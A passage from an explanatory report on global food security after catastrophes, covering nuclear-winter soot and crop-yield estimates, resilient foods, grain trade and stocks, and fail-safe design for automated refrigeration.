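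This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because much of the research relies on the same few climate simulations. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026), for example, reuses simulations of 5 and 150 million tonnes published in 2021.

*Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter* (Blouin, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) was the first study to test the crop models against plants grown in nuclear winter conditions. The researchers grew wheat, potatoes and canola (a type of rapeseed) in dim, cool chambers. In the chamber that imitated the tropics, six pots of wheat yielded 2.1 to 2.3 tonnes per hectare, about 60% of the world average. Potatoes and canola also did well, but those results come from only single pots of each.

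In the chamber that imitated a temperate country, the wheat stems collapsed under their own weight. The researchers still recovered 0.6 to 2.8 tonnes per hectare by hand, but they expect a machine to recover much less from plants lying flat. A farm with sickles and enough workers could therefore save grain that a combine harvester would leave in the field. Existing crop models don't include stem collapse, so they may overestimate temperate harvests.

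### How much soot would rise

Crop studies take the amount of soot in the stratosphere as given, but it is the least certain number in the whole chain. It can be written as

S = n × A × F × e × h

where n is the number of fires, A is the area each one burns, F is the mass of material burned per square metre, e is the share of that mass that becomes soot, and h is the share of the soot that reaches the stratosphere.

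Suppose 100 bombs each burn 13 km², roughly the area that burned in Hiroshima. Suppose also that 2% of the burned material becomes soot and 80% of that soot reaches the stratosphere. To put 5 million tonnes of soot there, the fires would have to burn about 240 kg of material per square metre, which is plausible only in very densely built districts. If they burned 50 kg per square metre and only a tenth of the soot reached the stratosphere, the total there would be 0.13 million tonnes, about 40 times less.

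Reisner and colleagues (2018), at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, got a result near the low end. They simulated a fire after a 15-kiloton explosion, basing the fuel on a suburb of Atlanta, and no firestorm formed. Scaled up to 100 explosions, the fires made 3.7 million tonnes of soot, of which about 0.2 million reached the stratosphere. Critics replied that an Atlanta suburb has much less to burn than the centre of an Indian or Pakistani city, and that the simulation covered only the first 40 minutes. Outside researchers also can't easily get the laboratory's code and data to check the result.

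Wagman and colleagues (2020), at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, found that the climate effect depended strongly on how much there was to burn. Smoke from sparsely built areas stayed low and rain removed it, while smoke from very densely built areas could cool the climate for years. Tarshish and Romps (2022) found that a firestorm's plume can reach the stratosphere only with the heat released by condensing water vapour, but the same condensation can produce rain that washes soot out.

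The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review ordered by the US Congress, does not settle the question. The committee ran no models and gave no estimate of its own. It found that scientists know too little about how modern building materials and rubble burn, whether firefighters could limit the fires, how much soot the fires would produce and how much of it rain would remove. It also noted that most models of rising smoke can't represent moisture properly.

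The committee proposed four war scenarios for future studies, the largest with 2,000 warheads. Xia and colleagues' largest scenario has 4,400, so its 150 million tonnes of soot is better treated as a worst case than as a forecast. The committee thought countries would be more likely to use around half their arsenals than all of them. At the study's launch, it called for more attention to the range of possible outcomes and less to extreme cases, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

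Ross (2025) points out in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that opinion on nuclear winter is split largely by employer. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories mostly doubt it. Ross argues that the laboratories benefit from a military strategy that nuclear winter would make self-defeating, because an attacker's own harvests would fail. That is a reason to want the laboratories' data published, but it doesn't show that their smoke simulations are wrong. Both groups largely agree that the world would cool substantially if a lot of soot rose high enough. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027, and the National Academies want several teams to simulate the same wars with different models, as climate scientists already do for global warming.

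### A model that tries to feed everyone

Xia and colleagues estimated how many people would starve if countries changed little. Rivers and colleagues asked how many could eat if countries adapted as well as they could to 150 million tonnes of soot. ALLFED, the charity behind much of the research on resilient foods, funded the Rivers study, and most of the team work for it.

Their model covers ten years, month by month. It treats the world as one country if food trade continues and runs separately for each country if it stops. Let Cₘ be the food available to people in month m, in kcal per person per day. The model chooses when people eat stored grain, slaughter animals and harvest seaweed so that z is as large as possible, subject to

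Cₘ ≥ 2,100 × z for every month m

The value z is the share of needs met in the worst month, so a plan that feeds people well for two years but leaves nothing for the third scores close to zero. After finding the best z, the model runs again to favour ordinary foods and avoid sudden changes in diet.

Several constraints limit the plan. People can't eat food before farms or factories have produced it. Without rationing, they use up stored food in the first 12 months. Seaweed can supply at most 10% of calories, and new farms, greenhouses and factories can expand only at set rates. In the table, each row adds a measure to those above it, and the brackets show the average food per person in kcal a day:

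| Measures | No food trade | Food trade continues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% (315) | not reported |
| Less waste, and an end to using food crops for biofuel (after 6 months) and feed (after 12) | 29% (610) | 52% (1,090) |
| Rationing of stored food | 37% (780) | not reported |
| People's needs met before animals and biofuel get any food crops | 51% (1,070) | 69% (1,450) |
| Resilient foods | 68% (1,430) | 109% (2,290) |

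Rivers and colleagues interpret each percentage as the share of people who could get a full 2,100 kcal while everyone else got nothing. Nobody could live for long on the average of 315 kcal.

Resilient foods add 17 percentage points without trade and 40 with it. Northern countries have most of the factories, but their fields are frozen, while tropical countries can still grow crops, so each group produces food that the other lacks. In the model, stopping food trade would leave 6% of needs unmet even with normal harvests.

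Rivers and colleagues didn't vary every assumption separately, but comparing their scenarios shows which ones matter most. Trade changes the result by 41 percentage points once resilient foods are in use. The main scenarios also assume countries can eat even the reserve they normally carry over to the next harvest. If they keep that reserve, the result with rationing falls from 37% to 28%. The model starts with enough stored food for about 12 months, whereas García Martínez, Behr and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient foods for preventing global famine*, a review with some of the same authors, put world stocks at around six months.

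The least realistic assumption is that industry survives. The model includes no damage to power grids, transport or factories, even though the war that produces the 150 million tonnes of soot would hit some of the most industrialised countries. Fertiliser and seed also stay available. Rivers and colleagues acknowledge this and call their percentages an upper bound on how many people would survive the famine.

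### What each resilient food needs

The five resilient foods in the model differ greatly in how much they depend on automated factories. Rivers and colleagues assumed the start times, and the last column is a rough judgement based on how each food is made.

| Food | Main needs | Start after the war | Need for automated factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool-tolerant crops | Seed, fertiliser, frost-free land, training | Larger harvests after 10 months | Low, apart from fertiliser |
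| Seaweed | Rope, boats, young plants, a way to dry it | Building from month 1 | Low at sea, high for rope |
| Simple greenhouses | Plastic film, timber, labour | Building from month 2 | Low on the farm, high for film |
| Sugar from plant fibre | Paper mills, wood or straw, enzymes | Conversion from month 2 | High |
| Single-cell protein | Natural gas, oxygen, ammonia, steel tanks | Building from month 2 | Very high |

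#### Cool-tolerant crops

Farmers in the tropics would replace part of their rice, maize and soybeans with wheat, potatoes, rapeseed and sugar beet. Rivers and colleagues assume that this switch raises crop output in the coldest year from 11% of normal to 17%. The later study by Blouin, Rivers and colleagues found that moving crops could roughly double output, so the earlier assumption may be cautious. In milder nuclear winters, farmers would often do best to grow more rice and maize, because these crops yield more calories wherever it is still warm enough.

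A shortage of seed could seriously limit planting. In the model, potatoes expand from 1.7% of food cropland to 14%. If that applied to all 1.43 billion hectares of the world's cropland, the extra area would need about 350 million tonnes of seed potatoes, close to a full year's potato harvest, at the usual two tonnes per hectare. Planting only frost-free land would require much less seed, but hungry people would still have to save potatoes for planting. García Martínez and colleagues add that farmers would need training in crops they may never have grown.

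#### Seaweed

Seaweed tolerates cold and dim light and needs no farmland. In the model, people build 2,100 km² of seaweed farms a day, which would take about 70,000 tonnes of synthetic rope fibre. The world made 223.5 tonnes a day in 2016. Rivers and colleagues reply that factories already make enough plastic and that the shortage is of machines to twist it into rope, but building the farms would still require about 300 times as much twisting capacity.

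The evidence cited for rapid growth is that seaweed farms in the South China Sea expanded from almost nothing in 2000 to 1,500 hectares in 2011. In the model, people would build that area of farms about every ten minutes. Drying the seaweed would also be difficult, because the air would be cold and damp and fuel might be scarce.

#### Greenhouses

The greenhouses in the model are wooden frames covered in plastic film, with no heating or lamps. In the tropics, they would reduce the cooling from 12.5°C to 9°C and raise yields by an estimated 44%. They would cover 190 million hectares, compared with about 1.3 million hectares of food greenhouses in 2019. An earlier estimate was that builders could cover 250 million hectares in 36 months, which would mean adding more than five times the 2019 area every month.

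Most of the construction could be done by hand, so the main limit is the number of factories that can make the film. The film also blocks some light, and García Martínez and colleagues say researchers still need to find out whether crops would grow properly under it when sunlight is already weak.

#### Sugar from plant fibre

Wood and straw consist largely of cellulose, a chain of sugar molecules that people can't digest. A paper mill already separates cellulose from the rest of the wood. To make food, workers would add tanks in which enzymes cut the chains into sugar, then filter and concentrate the liquid. Rivers and colleagues assume that two-thirds of the world's paper mills convert. Converting mills is faster than building new factories, but the mills need steam, large amounts of water, a steady supply of enzymes and working control systems.

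#### Single-cell protein

The single-cell protein in the model comes from bacteria that feed on natural gas. A factory pumps gas, oxygen and ammonia into a tank of bacteria, continuously draws off some of the liquid, and separates and dries the cells. Controllers have to keep the temperature, acidity and gas supply within narrow limits, partly because methane and oxygen can form an explosive mixture. Workers could hardly do this by hand if the controllers failed.

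These factories take longer to build and cost more than converted paper mills, but their product contains high-quality protein. In the model, construction stops after month 33 because a factory finished later would have too few years of high food prices to repay its cost. Without food trade, each of the five resilient foods feeds only another 2 to 6% of people, so none could replace the others.

### Growing food under lamps

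Indoor farms that grow crops in stacked layers under lamps are among the most automated ways to produce food, and they need no sunlight at all. But they use far too much electricity to replace field crops. A person who eats 2,100 kcal a day takes in about 2.4 kWh of food energy. The electricity needed to grow that food is

E = 2.4 ÷ (lamp × absorbed × growth × edible)

A good LED lamp turns about 60% of its electricity into light that plants can use, and the leaves absorb about 85% of that light. Photosynthesis might store 6% of the absorbed energy in the plant, and people can eat about half of the plant. Together, these give an overall efficiency of 1.5%, so growing one person's food takes about 160 kWh of electricity a day. Cooling and fans would add to this.

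A reasonable estimate is that crops grown under lamps turn 1 to 2% of the electricity into food energy, so feeding one person would take 120 to 240 kWh a day. The world generates about 10 kWh of electricity per person per day. Even if lamps used all of it, the crops could feed only 4 to 8% of people.

Measured yields suggest that even this range is optimistic. The wheat in the tropical growth chamber received 200 micromoles of light per square metre per second. If the lamps were on for 12 hours a day over a 120-day season, each square metre received about 63 kWh of light and produced grain containing about 0.85 kWh of food energy. With 60% efficient lamps, 0.8% of the electricity would end up as food energy, so feeding one person would take about 300 kWh of electricity a day.

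Commercial farms are less efficient. The 2021 Global CEA Census, an industry survey, found that indoor vertical farms used an average of 38.8 kWh per kilogram of produce. A kilogram of lettuce contains about 0.17 kWh of food energy, so at that rate the efficiency is less than 0.5%. These farms sell produce for its freshness and flavour, so their owners have little reason to maximise calories.

Bacteria that live on hydrogen need no light, so they could turn electricity into food much more efficiently than crops grown under lamps. If a fifth of the electricity used to make the hydrogen and run the factory ended up as energy in the food, a full diet would take about 12 kWh per person per day. That is still more than the world generates per person, but such factories could provide part of the diet. Lamps would be more useful for small, valuable jobs such as raising seedlings and keeping seed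 stocks alive.

### When sunlight and industry both fail

A nuclear war could block sunlight and also destroy much of the industry that the least sunlight-dependent foods rely on most. Rivers and colleagues assign single-cell protein factories to countries according to their share of the world's industrial capital, and sugar factories according to their wood pulp production. Both methods place much of the production in countries that the war would hit. Blouin, Jehn and Denkenberger estimate that a war with Russia would cut American industrial output by 58%.

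Surviving factories might still lack parts, gas or electricity. A converted paper mill in Brazil, for example, could be undamaged but unable to import enzymes or replace a failed controller. High-altitude nuclear explosions could also cause long blackouts in countries that no bomb had struck.

In the 1980s, SCOPE's international assessment, *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume II*, considered the loss of farm inputs separately from the change in climate. It concluded that the two effects together could leave as much as a whole hemisphere with little or no farm production.

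Monteiro, Hinge and colleagues (2025) have now modelled this combination for 150 million tonnes of soot in *Cropland expansion in a nuclear winter with loss of industry*. In their scenario, farmers plough with working animals and grow winter wheat without artificial fertiliser. The animals could cultivate over 700 million hectares of existing cropland and 120 million hectares of new land, mostly in the tropics. *Expansion of cropland area in a nuclear winter scenario*, also by Monteiro, Hinge and colleagues, describes a method for such estimates. It ranks land so that people clear the most productive first, and counts the animals, ploughs and sickles they would need.

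Over seven years, farmers in the model grow 8.3 billion tonnes of wheat, and working animals eat a quarter of it. The rest comes to about 0.9 billion tonnes a year, or roughly 1,000 kcal per person per day if it were shared equally. Because countries don't trade in the scenario, some have a surplus while others starve, and the wheat meets only 30% of the world's needs. An earlier abstract of *Cropland expansion in a nuclear winter with loss of industry* gave a more optimistic estimate, with enough wheat for more than half the world by the fourth year.

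Either figure would mean billions of deaths, but 30% is twice what Rivers and colleagues found for a world with industry and no adaptation. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because theirs describes the worst month and includes all food. Still, the comparison suggests that preparing to farm with animals could matter as much as keeping factories running.

The model doesn't resolve the conflict between eating cattle and keeping them to plough. If hungry people slaughtered most of their cattle in the first year, too few might be left when it was time to sow the wheat. Farmers would need to decide within months which animals to keep and train, then guard and feed them through the coldest years.

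Machines would make clearing land much easier. *Expansion of Cropland Area During an Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenario* (Monteiro, Hinge and colleagues, 2024) estimates that new cropland could meet 9 to 34% of the world's calorie needs within the first year, but most of the clearing would depend on bulldozers and forestry equipment. Northern countries with frozen fields could ship their machines to the tropics if they still had fuel, ports and a reason to help.

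People could still produce some simple foods after both losses. Cows can turn grass and straw into milk, and Rivers and colleagues estimate that this could supply about 8.5% of the world's calories. Modern dairy cows may not do well on this diet, because farmers have bred them for diets rich in grain. If the power was out, people would have to milk them by hand.

### Cost, nutrition and politics

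A fair objection is that people who can't afford food today could not buy protein from a new factory during a famine. Rivers and colleagues reply that they chose foods partly for their low cost, and that their model uses the cheaper ones first. They estimate that preparing would cost $30 million to $300 million, or at most about four cents per person alive. But this covers only research and trial plants. The greenhouses, rope and factories would cost vastly more, and somebody would have to pay for them during an economic collapse.

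Two precedents have been used to argue that construction could be fast. During the Second World War, British, Belgian and Dutch farmers switched quickly from livestock and cash crops to staple foods, and during COVID-19, companies set up new production lines. These examples show that governments and companies can redirect production within months, but not that an industry can grow 300-fold. Wartime Britain also had normal sunlight and food imports from North America.

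Trials would be more convincing than historical parallels. A government could pay one paper mill to switch to making sugar for a month, or time a crew building a hectare of greenhouse. García Martínez and colleagues recommend such pilots for several foods and note that nobody has tested building greenhouses quickly on a mass scale.

Rivers and colleagues counted only calories, but a diet of sugar and wheat can provide enough calories and still make people ill. They rely on a separate study by Pham and colleagues (2022), which found that a carefully planned mix of resilient foods could meet most nutritional needs. Planning matters because some of these foods are safe only in limited amounts. Seaweed, for example, contains a lot of iodine, although boiling and washing remove some of it. Asal and colleagues (2025) are less optimistic about poor countries, where they expect malnutrition unless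 trade continues and rich countries send a lot of aid.

Political cooperation may be the hardest condition to meet. Governments banned food exports during the rice crisis of 2007–08, the first months of COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine, all far smaller disturbances than a nuclear winter. Rivers and colleagues expect most food trade to stop unless countries have made agreements beforehand. They argue that resilient foods would help, because a government that expects to feed its own people has less reason to ban exports. That seems plausible for countries with a surplus. García Martínez and colleagues report that Argentina could feed almost four times its population in the worst case if it stopped using crops for meat and biofuel. But seaweed farms and factories would take many months to produce much food, and governments would probably decide about exports in the first few weeks.

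## How trade and stocks spread or absorb a shortage

Trade usually protects people from a bad harvest, because another country's surplus can replace the missing food. It can also bring a shortage to countries whose own harvests were normal.

### From a closed port to a kitchen

Suppose a country imports most of its wheat and its main supplier's port closes. Households don't notice for a few weeks, because ships that left earlier keep arriving and the mills have grain in their silos. But the price of the next cargo rises within hours as buyers look for other sellers. Governments elsewhere then come under pressure to keep their own grain at home. If the port stays closed and no other seller can fill the gap, the mills eventually run out.

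Cyberattacks, like wars, can close ports. In November 2023 DP World Australia, which handles about 40% of the country's containers, disconnected its network for three days after an intrusion, and about 30,000 containers piled up. Grain mostly travels in bulk ships, so the delay mattered more for packaged and refrigerated food.

A small shortage of a staple can raise its price a lot, because people cut back on almost everything else before they cut back on bread or rice. If supply falls by a share s, the price changes by roughly

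P₁ ÷ P₀ = (1 − s)^(−1/e)

where e measures how strongly buyers react to price. With e at 0.2, a 10% price rise reduces purchases by about 2%. A 5% shortage then raises the price by 29%, a 10% shortage raises it by 69%, and a 40% shortage multiplies it by almost 13. Hinge, Gajewski and colleagues (2026), in *Calculating equilibrium cereal prices during a multi-year productivity shock*, used a much fuller model and also found that cereal prices could rise more than tenfold. In their model, the harm to poor people depends heavily on how accurately anyone forecasts the severity of the shock, presumably because countries that expect a quick recovery use up their grain too early.

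Wheat makes up perhaps a tenth of the price of a loaf of bread in a rich country, so if the wheat price doubles, the loaf costs about a tenth more. A family that buys plain flour and spends half its income on food has to eat less when the wheat price doubles.

Export bans can cause a crisis even when there is enough food. World rice harvests were good in 2007 and 2008, but India restricted exports in October 2007, and Vietnam and others followed. Importers such as the Philippines rushed to buy, and the price of rice roughly tripled in about six months. Martin and Anderson (2012) estimated that trade restrictions explained 45% of the rise in rice prices and almost 30% of the rise in wheat prices in those years. Rice prices began to fall when Japan said it would release rice from its warehouses, before any of it had left the country.

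An export ban helps the government that imposes it, at least for a while, by keeping food cheap at home. But it leaves less food for other countries, which gives the next exporter a reason to impose its own ban.

### Smaller stocks and automatic orders

How soon customers notice a missed delivery depends on how much the shop keeps, and automated ordering reduces that amount. A shop's average stock of a product is roughly

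stock = dR ÷ 2 + zσ√(R + L)

Here d is average daily sales, R is the number of days between orders, L is the number of days an order takes to arrive, σ is the standard deviation of daily sales, and z is the safety margin. The first term is the stock that customers buy between deliveries, and the second covers unusually busy days.

Suppose a shop sells 100 packs of rice a day, with σ at 30 and z at 2. If the manager orders once a week and waits two days for delivery, the shop holds 350 + 180 = 530 packs on average, enough for more than five days. If software uses till data to order every night for the next day, the shop needs 50 + 85 = 135 packs, enough for about 32 hours. If worried customers buy twice as much as usual, those 135 packs last about 16 hours.

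In an ordinary year the second shop is better in nearly every way. Its food is fresher, it throws less away, and it pays for less storage. A chain with live sales data can also send more food to shops that are running out, or limit how much each customer may buy. But ordering software forecasts from past sales, so it can treat a few days of hoarding as lasting demand and order far too much. It can also order too little of a product that has sold out, because there are no sales while the shelf is empty, unless the programmers have allowed for that.

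A small increase in buying can empty shelves. In March 2020, British households bought about £1 billion more food than usual over three weeks, according to the British Retail Consortium. This was an increase of only about 15%. Farms and factories were working normally, but many shops ran out of pasta, rice and flour.

Stocks are usually larger further up the supply chain:

| Holder | Approximate stock |
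|---|---|
| American food shops, all products | 3 weeks of sales |
| The American wholesaler UNFI | 4 weeks of sales |
| Switzerland's compulsory reserves of grain, rice, sugar and cooking oil | 3 to 4 months |
| Finland's emergency grain reserve | At least 6 months |
| China's wheat reserves, according to an official in 2021 | 18 months |

The figure for American shops comes from Census Bureau data on the value of goods, so it includes spices and tinned food that sit on the shelf for months as well as bread and milk, which last a day or two.

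Stored food eases a shortage only if someone can deliver it. When a cyberattack hit the grocery distributor UNFI in 2025, its warehouses probably still held weeks of food while its customers ran short. National grain reserves also depend on lorries, mills and bakeries, and they are easy to cut when food is plentiful. Norway closed its reserve in 2003 and started rebuilding one in 2024.

### A model of the grain trade

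In *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) calculated how failed harvests would change trade in wheat, maize, soybeans and rice, which supply about 60% of the calories people eat. Earlier studies of global catastrophes mostly assumed that food trade would either continue as now or stop completely.

Each crop has its own network, built from 2022 trade figures. Countries are points, and each arrow shows the tonnes shipped from one country to another. Re-exported grain is counted as coming from the country that grew it. The networks leave out the smallest three-quarters of trade flows, which made little difference because a few large flows dominate the total.

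The researchers then reduced each country's exports by the same percentage as its yield. If country i normally ships Xᵢⱼ tonnes to country j and loses a share ℓᵢ of its yield, country j's imports become

M′ⱼ = Σᵢ Xᵢⱼ(1 − ℓᵢ)

The percentage of its imports a country loses is therefore the average of its suppliers' percentage yield losses, weighted by how much it buys from each. If a country buys 60% of its imported wheat from a supplier that loses 90% of its yield, and 40% from one that loses 20%, its wheat imports fall by 62%.

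For a global loss of industry, Jehn and colleagues used Moersdorf and colleagues' estimates of yield losses in the later years, after fuel and fertiliser have run out. For abrupt sunlight reduction, they used the third year after a war between India and Pakistan that puts 37 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. The typical country loses about the same share of its wheat yield in both cases, so any difference in the wheat trade comes mainly from which countries lose the most.

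| Crop | Imports lost after a loss of industry | Imports lost after a reduction in sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 20–30% in most countries, 40–60% in some African and European ones | Up to 100% |
| Maize | Similar losses worldwide | Most or all in nearly every northern country |
| Soybeans | 20–40% in most countries | Large, but smaller for countries that buy from Brazil |
| Rice | 20–30% in most countries | 30–50% in most countries |

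Across the four crops, most countries lose 50 to 100% of their imports when sunlight falls, compared with 25 to 50% when industry fails. Cold does the most damage in the far north, where Canada, Russia and much of the United States grow grain for export. A loss of industry affects every country, so no group of exporters stops exporting completely. Rice is affected least because India, the largest exporter, stays fairly warm and uses less fertiliser and machinery than many other exporters.

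The United States, Norway and Mongolia can lose all their wheat imports when sunlight falls. Losing imports matters less for the United States, which normally exports much more wheat than it buys, but its own harvest would also fail. In tonnes, the largest import losses are in China, Türkiye, Indonesia and Egypt. Türkiye loses about 8 million tonnes, and because it is the world's largest flour exporter, part of that loss would fall on people in Iraq and other countries that buy its flour. The model does not show this effect because it tracks wheat only as grain.

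Australia would be the only large wheat exporter left. If it stopped selling, the international wheat trade would practically end.

Smaller wars can also disrupt trade. If a war produces 5 million tonnes of soot, some countries lose half their maize imports. With 16 million tonnes, many countries lose between 40% and nearly all of their imports of each crop, and with 150 million, most countries' imports almost stop. If a war both reduces sunlight and disables industry, many countries lose 70 to 100% of their imports.

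Jehn and colleagues also measured how far countries' trading groups would change. An algorithm sorted the countries into groups that trade mostly with each other, and the researchers compared each country's group before and after the catastrophe:

change = 1 − (countries in both groups ÷ countries in either group)

If a country starts in a group of ten, and its new group contains six of those ten plus two others, the change is 1 − 6 ÷ 12 = 0.5. After a loss of industry, most groups stay nearly the same, but those of Britain, Ireland, Iran, Senegal and the Democratic Republic of Congo change completely. When sunlight falls, the wheat groups of almost half of all countries change. The model allows no new trade links, so these groups change because some existing links shrink much more than others.

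In another test, the researchers removed countries from the network one by one. The network weakened slowly when they removed countries at random, but when they removed the busiest exporters first, it collapsed after 10 to 20% of them had gone. The grain trade can therefore cope with many small failures but could collapse if a few large exporters fail together.

### What the trade model leaves out

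The model's most important assumption is that countries keep exporting the same share of their harvest when it shrinks. Suppose a country harvests 100 million tonnes, uses 70 million and exports 30 million. After a 20% loss, it exports 24 million tonnes under this assumption. If it supplied its own people and animals first, it would export only 10 million, and after a 30% loss it would export nothing. Jehn and colleagues expect many countries to ban exports, so they consider their results the minimum disruption to trade, unless resilient foods replace some of the lost harvest.

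Exporters could also do better than in the model. If animals eat about half of the grain the same country uses at home, halving their grain feed would let the country lose a fifth of its harvest and still export nearly as much as before. Farmers could also switch to winter wheat, which tolerates cold better than the spring wheat in the yield data.

The table also makes the comparison between the two catastrophes look clearer than it is. The model counts only lost yields, so ships, trains and ports keep working even after a global loss of industry. In reality they would soon run short of fuel. Jehn and colleagues acknowledge that a loss of industry could therefore disrupt trade more than a loss of sunlight.

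### Sixty years of bad harvests

Nothing on the scale of these scenarios has happened since reliable records began. *The largest crop production shocks* (Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues, 2026) looks for the worst year for crop production in each of 197 countries between 1961 and 2023. It adds up the calories from 27 crops and fits a smooth trend to each country's total, using the seven years before and after each year. A shock is the percentage by which production falls below that trend, counted only if production was also lower than the year before.

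World production fell furthest below the trend in 1988, by just over 5.5%. Drought had cut the American harvest by 29%, and the United States grew about a fifth of the world's crop calories. Multiplying the two gives 5.8%, so the drought accounts for essentially the whole shortfall.

Individual countries have had far larger losses. In their worst years they lost 29% on average, and Botswana once lost 80%. Drought was the most common cause.

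| Event | Food production lost |
|---|---|
| Worst year for the world, 1961–2023 | 5.5% |
| Average of each country's worst year | 29% |
| Many European countries in the Second World War | 20–40% |
| Modelled loss of industry, later years | 35–48%, depending on the crop |
| Modelled nuclear winter, 150 million tonnes of soot | About 90% in the worst years |

The modelled loss of industry causes a shock six to nine times as large as the worst global one since 1961. Jehn and colleagues cite estimates that the Second World War reduced the world's food supply per person by only 5 to 12%. Individual countries have survived losses of 30% or more, but they could usually get food from elsewhere. The historical record is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if all countries had their worst year at the same time.

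Good harvests in some places usually offset bad ones in others, as long as the cause of the bad harvests is local. On average, at least one continent had a harvest shock of 5% or more every 1.8 years, but the world as a whole had only one in 63 years. Much of Africa, the Middle East and Central Asia tends to have good harvests when the big producers have bad ones.

The method would understate a drop in production that lasted ten years, because the trend would fall too. The data also begin too late to cover most of China's great famine of 1959–61, the worst food disaster of the century. And production figures don't measure whether people eat. South Sudan's largest shock was only 8.3%, in 2017, but it had a famine that year because food aid was withheld as a weapon of war.

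### How long the world's grain would last

FAO expects the world to hold a record 979.9 million tonnes of cereals at the end of the 2026/27 season, according to *ФАО вновь повысила прогноз запасов зерновых на конец сезона* (2026), a report by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ. The world uses 2,974 million tonnes a year, so these stocks would cover about 120 days of normal use (979.9 ÷ 2,974 × 365). If people ate all of the grain and animals got none, it would last about nine months. This difference partly explains why published estimates of the world's food stocks vary so much.

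Many countries could not get this grain. China doesn't publish its reserves, but American estimates in recent years have put about half of the world's grain stocks there, which leaves about 490 million tonnes for the rest of the world. Rice News Today (2026) reproduces a US forecast that China will harvest 604 million tonnes of grain in 2026/27, and with imports it probably uses about 630 million. The rest of the world uses 2,344 million tonnes a year, so its stocks would last 76 days.

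Some of the remaining stock is not really spare, because mills, silos and ships need grain passing through them to keep working. If this takes up 30 days' use, which is only a guess, 46 days are left. Dividing the days of stock by the size of the shortfall shows how long each amount would last:

| Stock | Days of normal use | Covers a 10% shortfall for | Covers a 40% shortfall for |
|---|---|---|---|
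| All stocks, shared worldwide | 120 | 3.3 years | 10 months |
| Stocks outside China | 76 | 2.1 years | 6 months |
| Stocks outside China, less working stock | 46 | 15 months | Under 4 months |

Stocks could therefore easily cover a shock like the one in 1988, but they would run out within a year of a global loss of industry if people and animals kept eating as before. After such a loss, they would mainly give governments a few months to switch grain from animals to people.

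These figures describe the low point of the year, just before each country's new harvest. Much more grain would be in store if a catastrophe struck soon after the northern harvest. The totals are also uncertain. For example, *Impact of the Ukrainian crisis on the global food security*, a 2023 model of how the war in Ukraine affects other countries, assumes that countries draw on their stocks at the usual rate, because its data show only changes in stocks, not their size.

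Record grain stocks can be a sign that trade is disrupted. FAO's *World Food Situation* (2026) attributes most of this season's increase to wheat that Russia and Ukraine can't export normally because of the fighting around the Black Sea. *USDA Cuts Black Sea Wheat Exports as Global Trade Slows* (Good, 2026) reports a forecast that the two countries will have 27 million tonnes of wheat in store at the end of the season. World trade in cereals is shrinking by 4% over the same period, according to ПРАЙМ. Importers can therefore buy less grain than a year ago, even though the world has more of it.

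The major exporters' stocks are therefore another useful measure. AgroSpectrum Asia's *FAO's latest outlook paints a picture of record harvests* reported in December 2025 that these stocks would reach 22.3% of the exporters' combined home use and exports, the highest since the early 1990s. That would cover about 81 days of both. Importers could probably buy some of it unless the exporters banned sales abroad.

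### When more suppliers help

Gomez, Mejia and colleagues (2021), in *Supply chain diversity buffers cities against food shocks*, studied food deliveries to American cities from 2012 to 2015, when drought affected most of the country. Cities had fewer and smaller drops in supply when their suppliers were more diverse, a measure based on differences such as distance and climate as well as the number of suppliers. The researchers estimated that this diversity could make a city up to 15% more resistant to mild and moderate shocks. The data cover only four years in one rich country with working roads, so they don't show how much diversity would help in a global catastrophe.

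After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, an agreement reopened some Black Sea ports, and other grain left by river and rail through Europe. These exports and good harvests elsewhere limited the rise in wheat prices, according to research cited by Jehn and colleagues. AMIS (2025), which the G20 countries set up to share data on crops and stocks, argues that varied suppliers and open data keep markets steadier than long-term price controls, which have rarely worked. Good data can calm buyers who would otherwise hoard, but nervous governments can also use them to decide when to ban exports.

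In projections from another study that Jehn and colleagues cite, trade softens the effects of climate change on food in 60% of low-income countries but worsens them in 53% of high-income ones. The effect depends on whether a country's suppliers are in places where harvests will improve or decline.

In the trade model, a country that buys wheat from ten northern exporters, each of which loses 90% of its yield, loses 90% of its imports, just as it would with one supplier. If it moved a third of its purchases to a southern exporter that loses 30%, its loss would fall to 70%. But Australia normally ships only about an eighth of internationally traded wheat, so few countries could protect themselves this way at the same time. The others would need to hold larger reserves or grow more food at home.

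## Designs that let automated systems fail safely

Reserves cover a shortage once it has begun. Equipment that fails safely can prevent some shortages by keeping food usable after a fault and giving people time to take over. Most of these measures are old and cheap, and each protects against only some failures.

### A freezer with a false setting

Suppose a shop's walk-in freezer holds a tonne of food at −20°C. At 1 a.m. an intruder stops the cooling and keeps the 4 kW defrost heaters on, much as attackers did in France in October 2026. Another 0.3 kW of heat leaks in through the walls. Each kilowatt-hour warms the food by about 1.8°C until it starts to thaw at roughly −2°C. If nobody acts until a technician arrives at 11 a.m., the freezer takes in 43 kWh, and nearly half the ice in the food melts.

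An independent cut-out is a simple thermostat on the coil, wired between the heaters and their power supply. When the coil gets too warm, the thermostat breaks the circuit, whatever the controller commands. The part costs tens of euros, plus the electrician's fee. Many freezers already have one, but the 50°C reported in France suggests that some shops lacked a working one.

A separate alarm has its own sensor, battery and mobile connection. Because it has to ignore the brief warming of a normal defrost, it might call an employee only after an hour, and the employee might take another hour to arrive. The alarm helps only if the employee knows how to switch off the heaters at the fuse box and run the cooling without the controller.

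| Protection | When someone intervenes | State of the food |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 a.m. (technician) | Nearly half the ice has melted |
| Trained employee | 7 a.m. (start of shift) | Almost a quarter has melted |
| Alarm and trained employee | 3 a.m. | About −5°C on average, outer packs thawing |
| Cut-out alone | 11 a.m. (technician) | −13°C |
| All three | 3 a.m. | −17°C |

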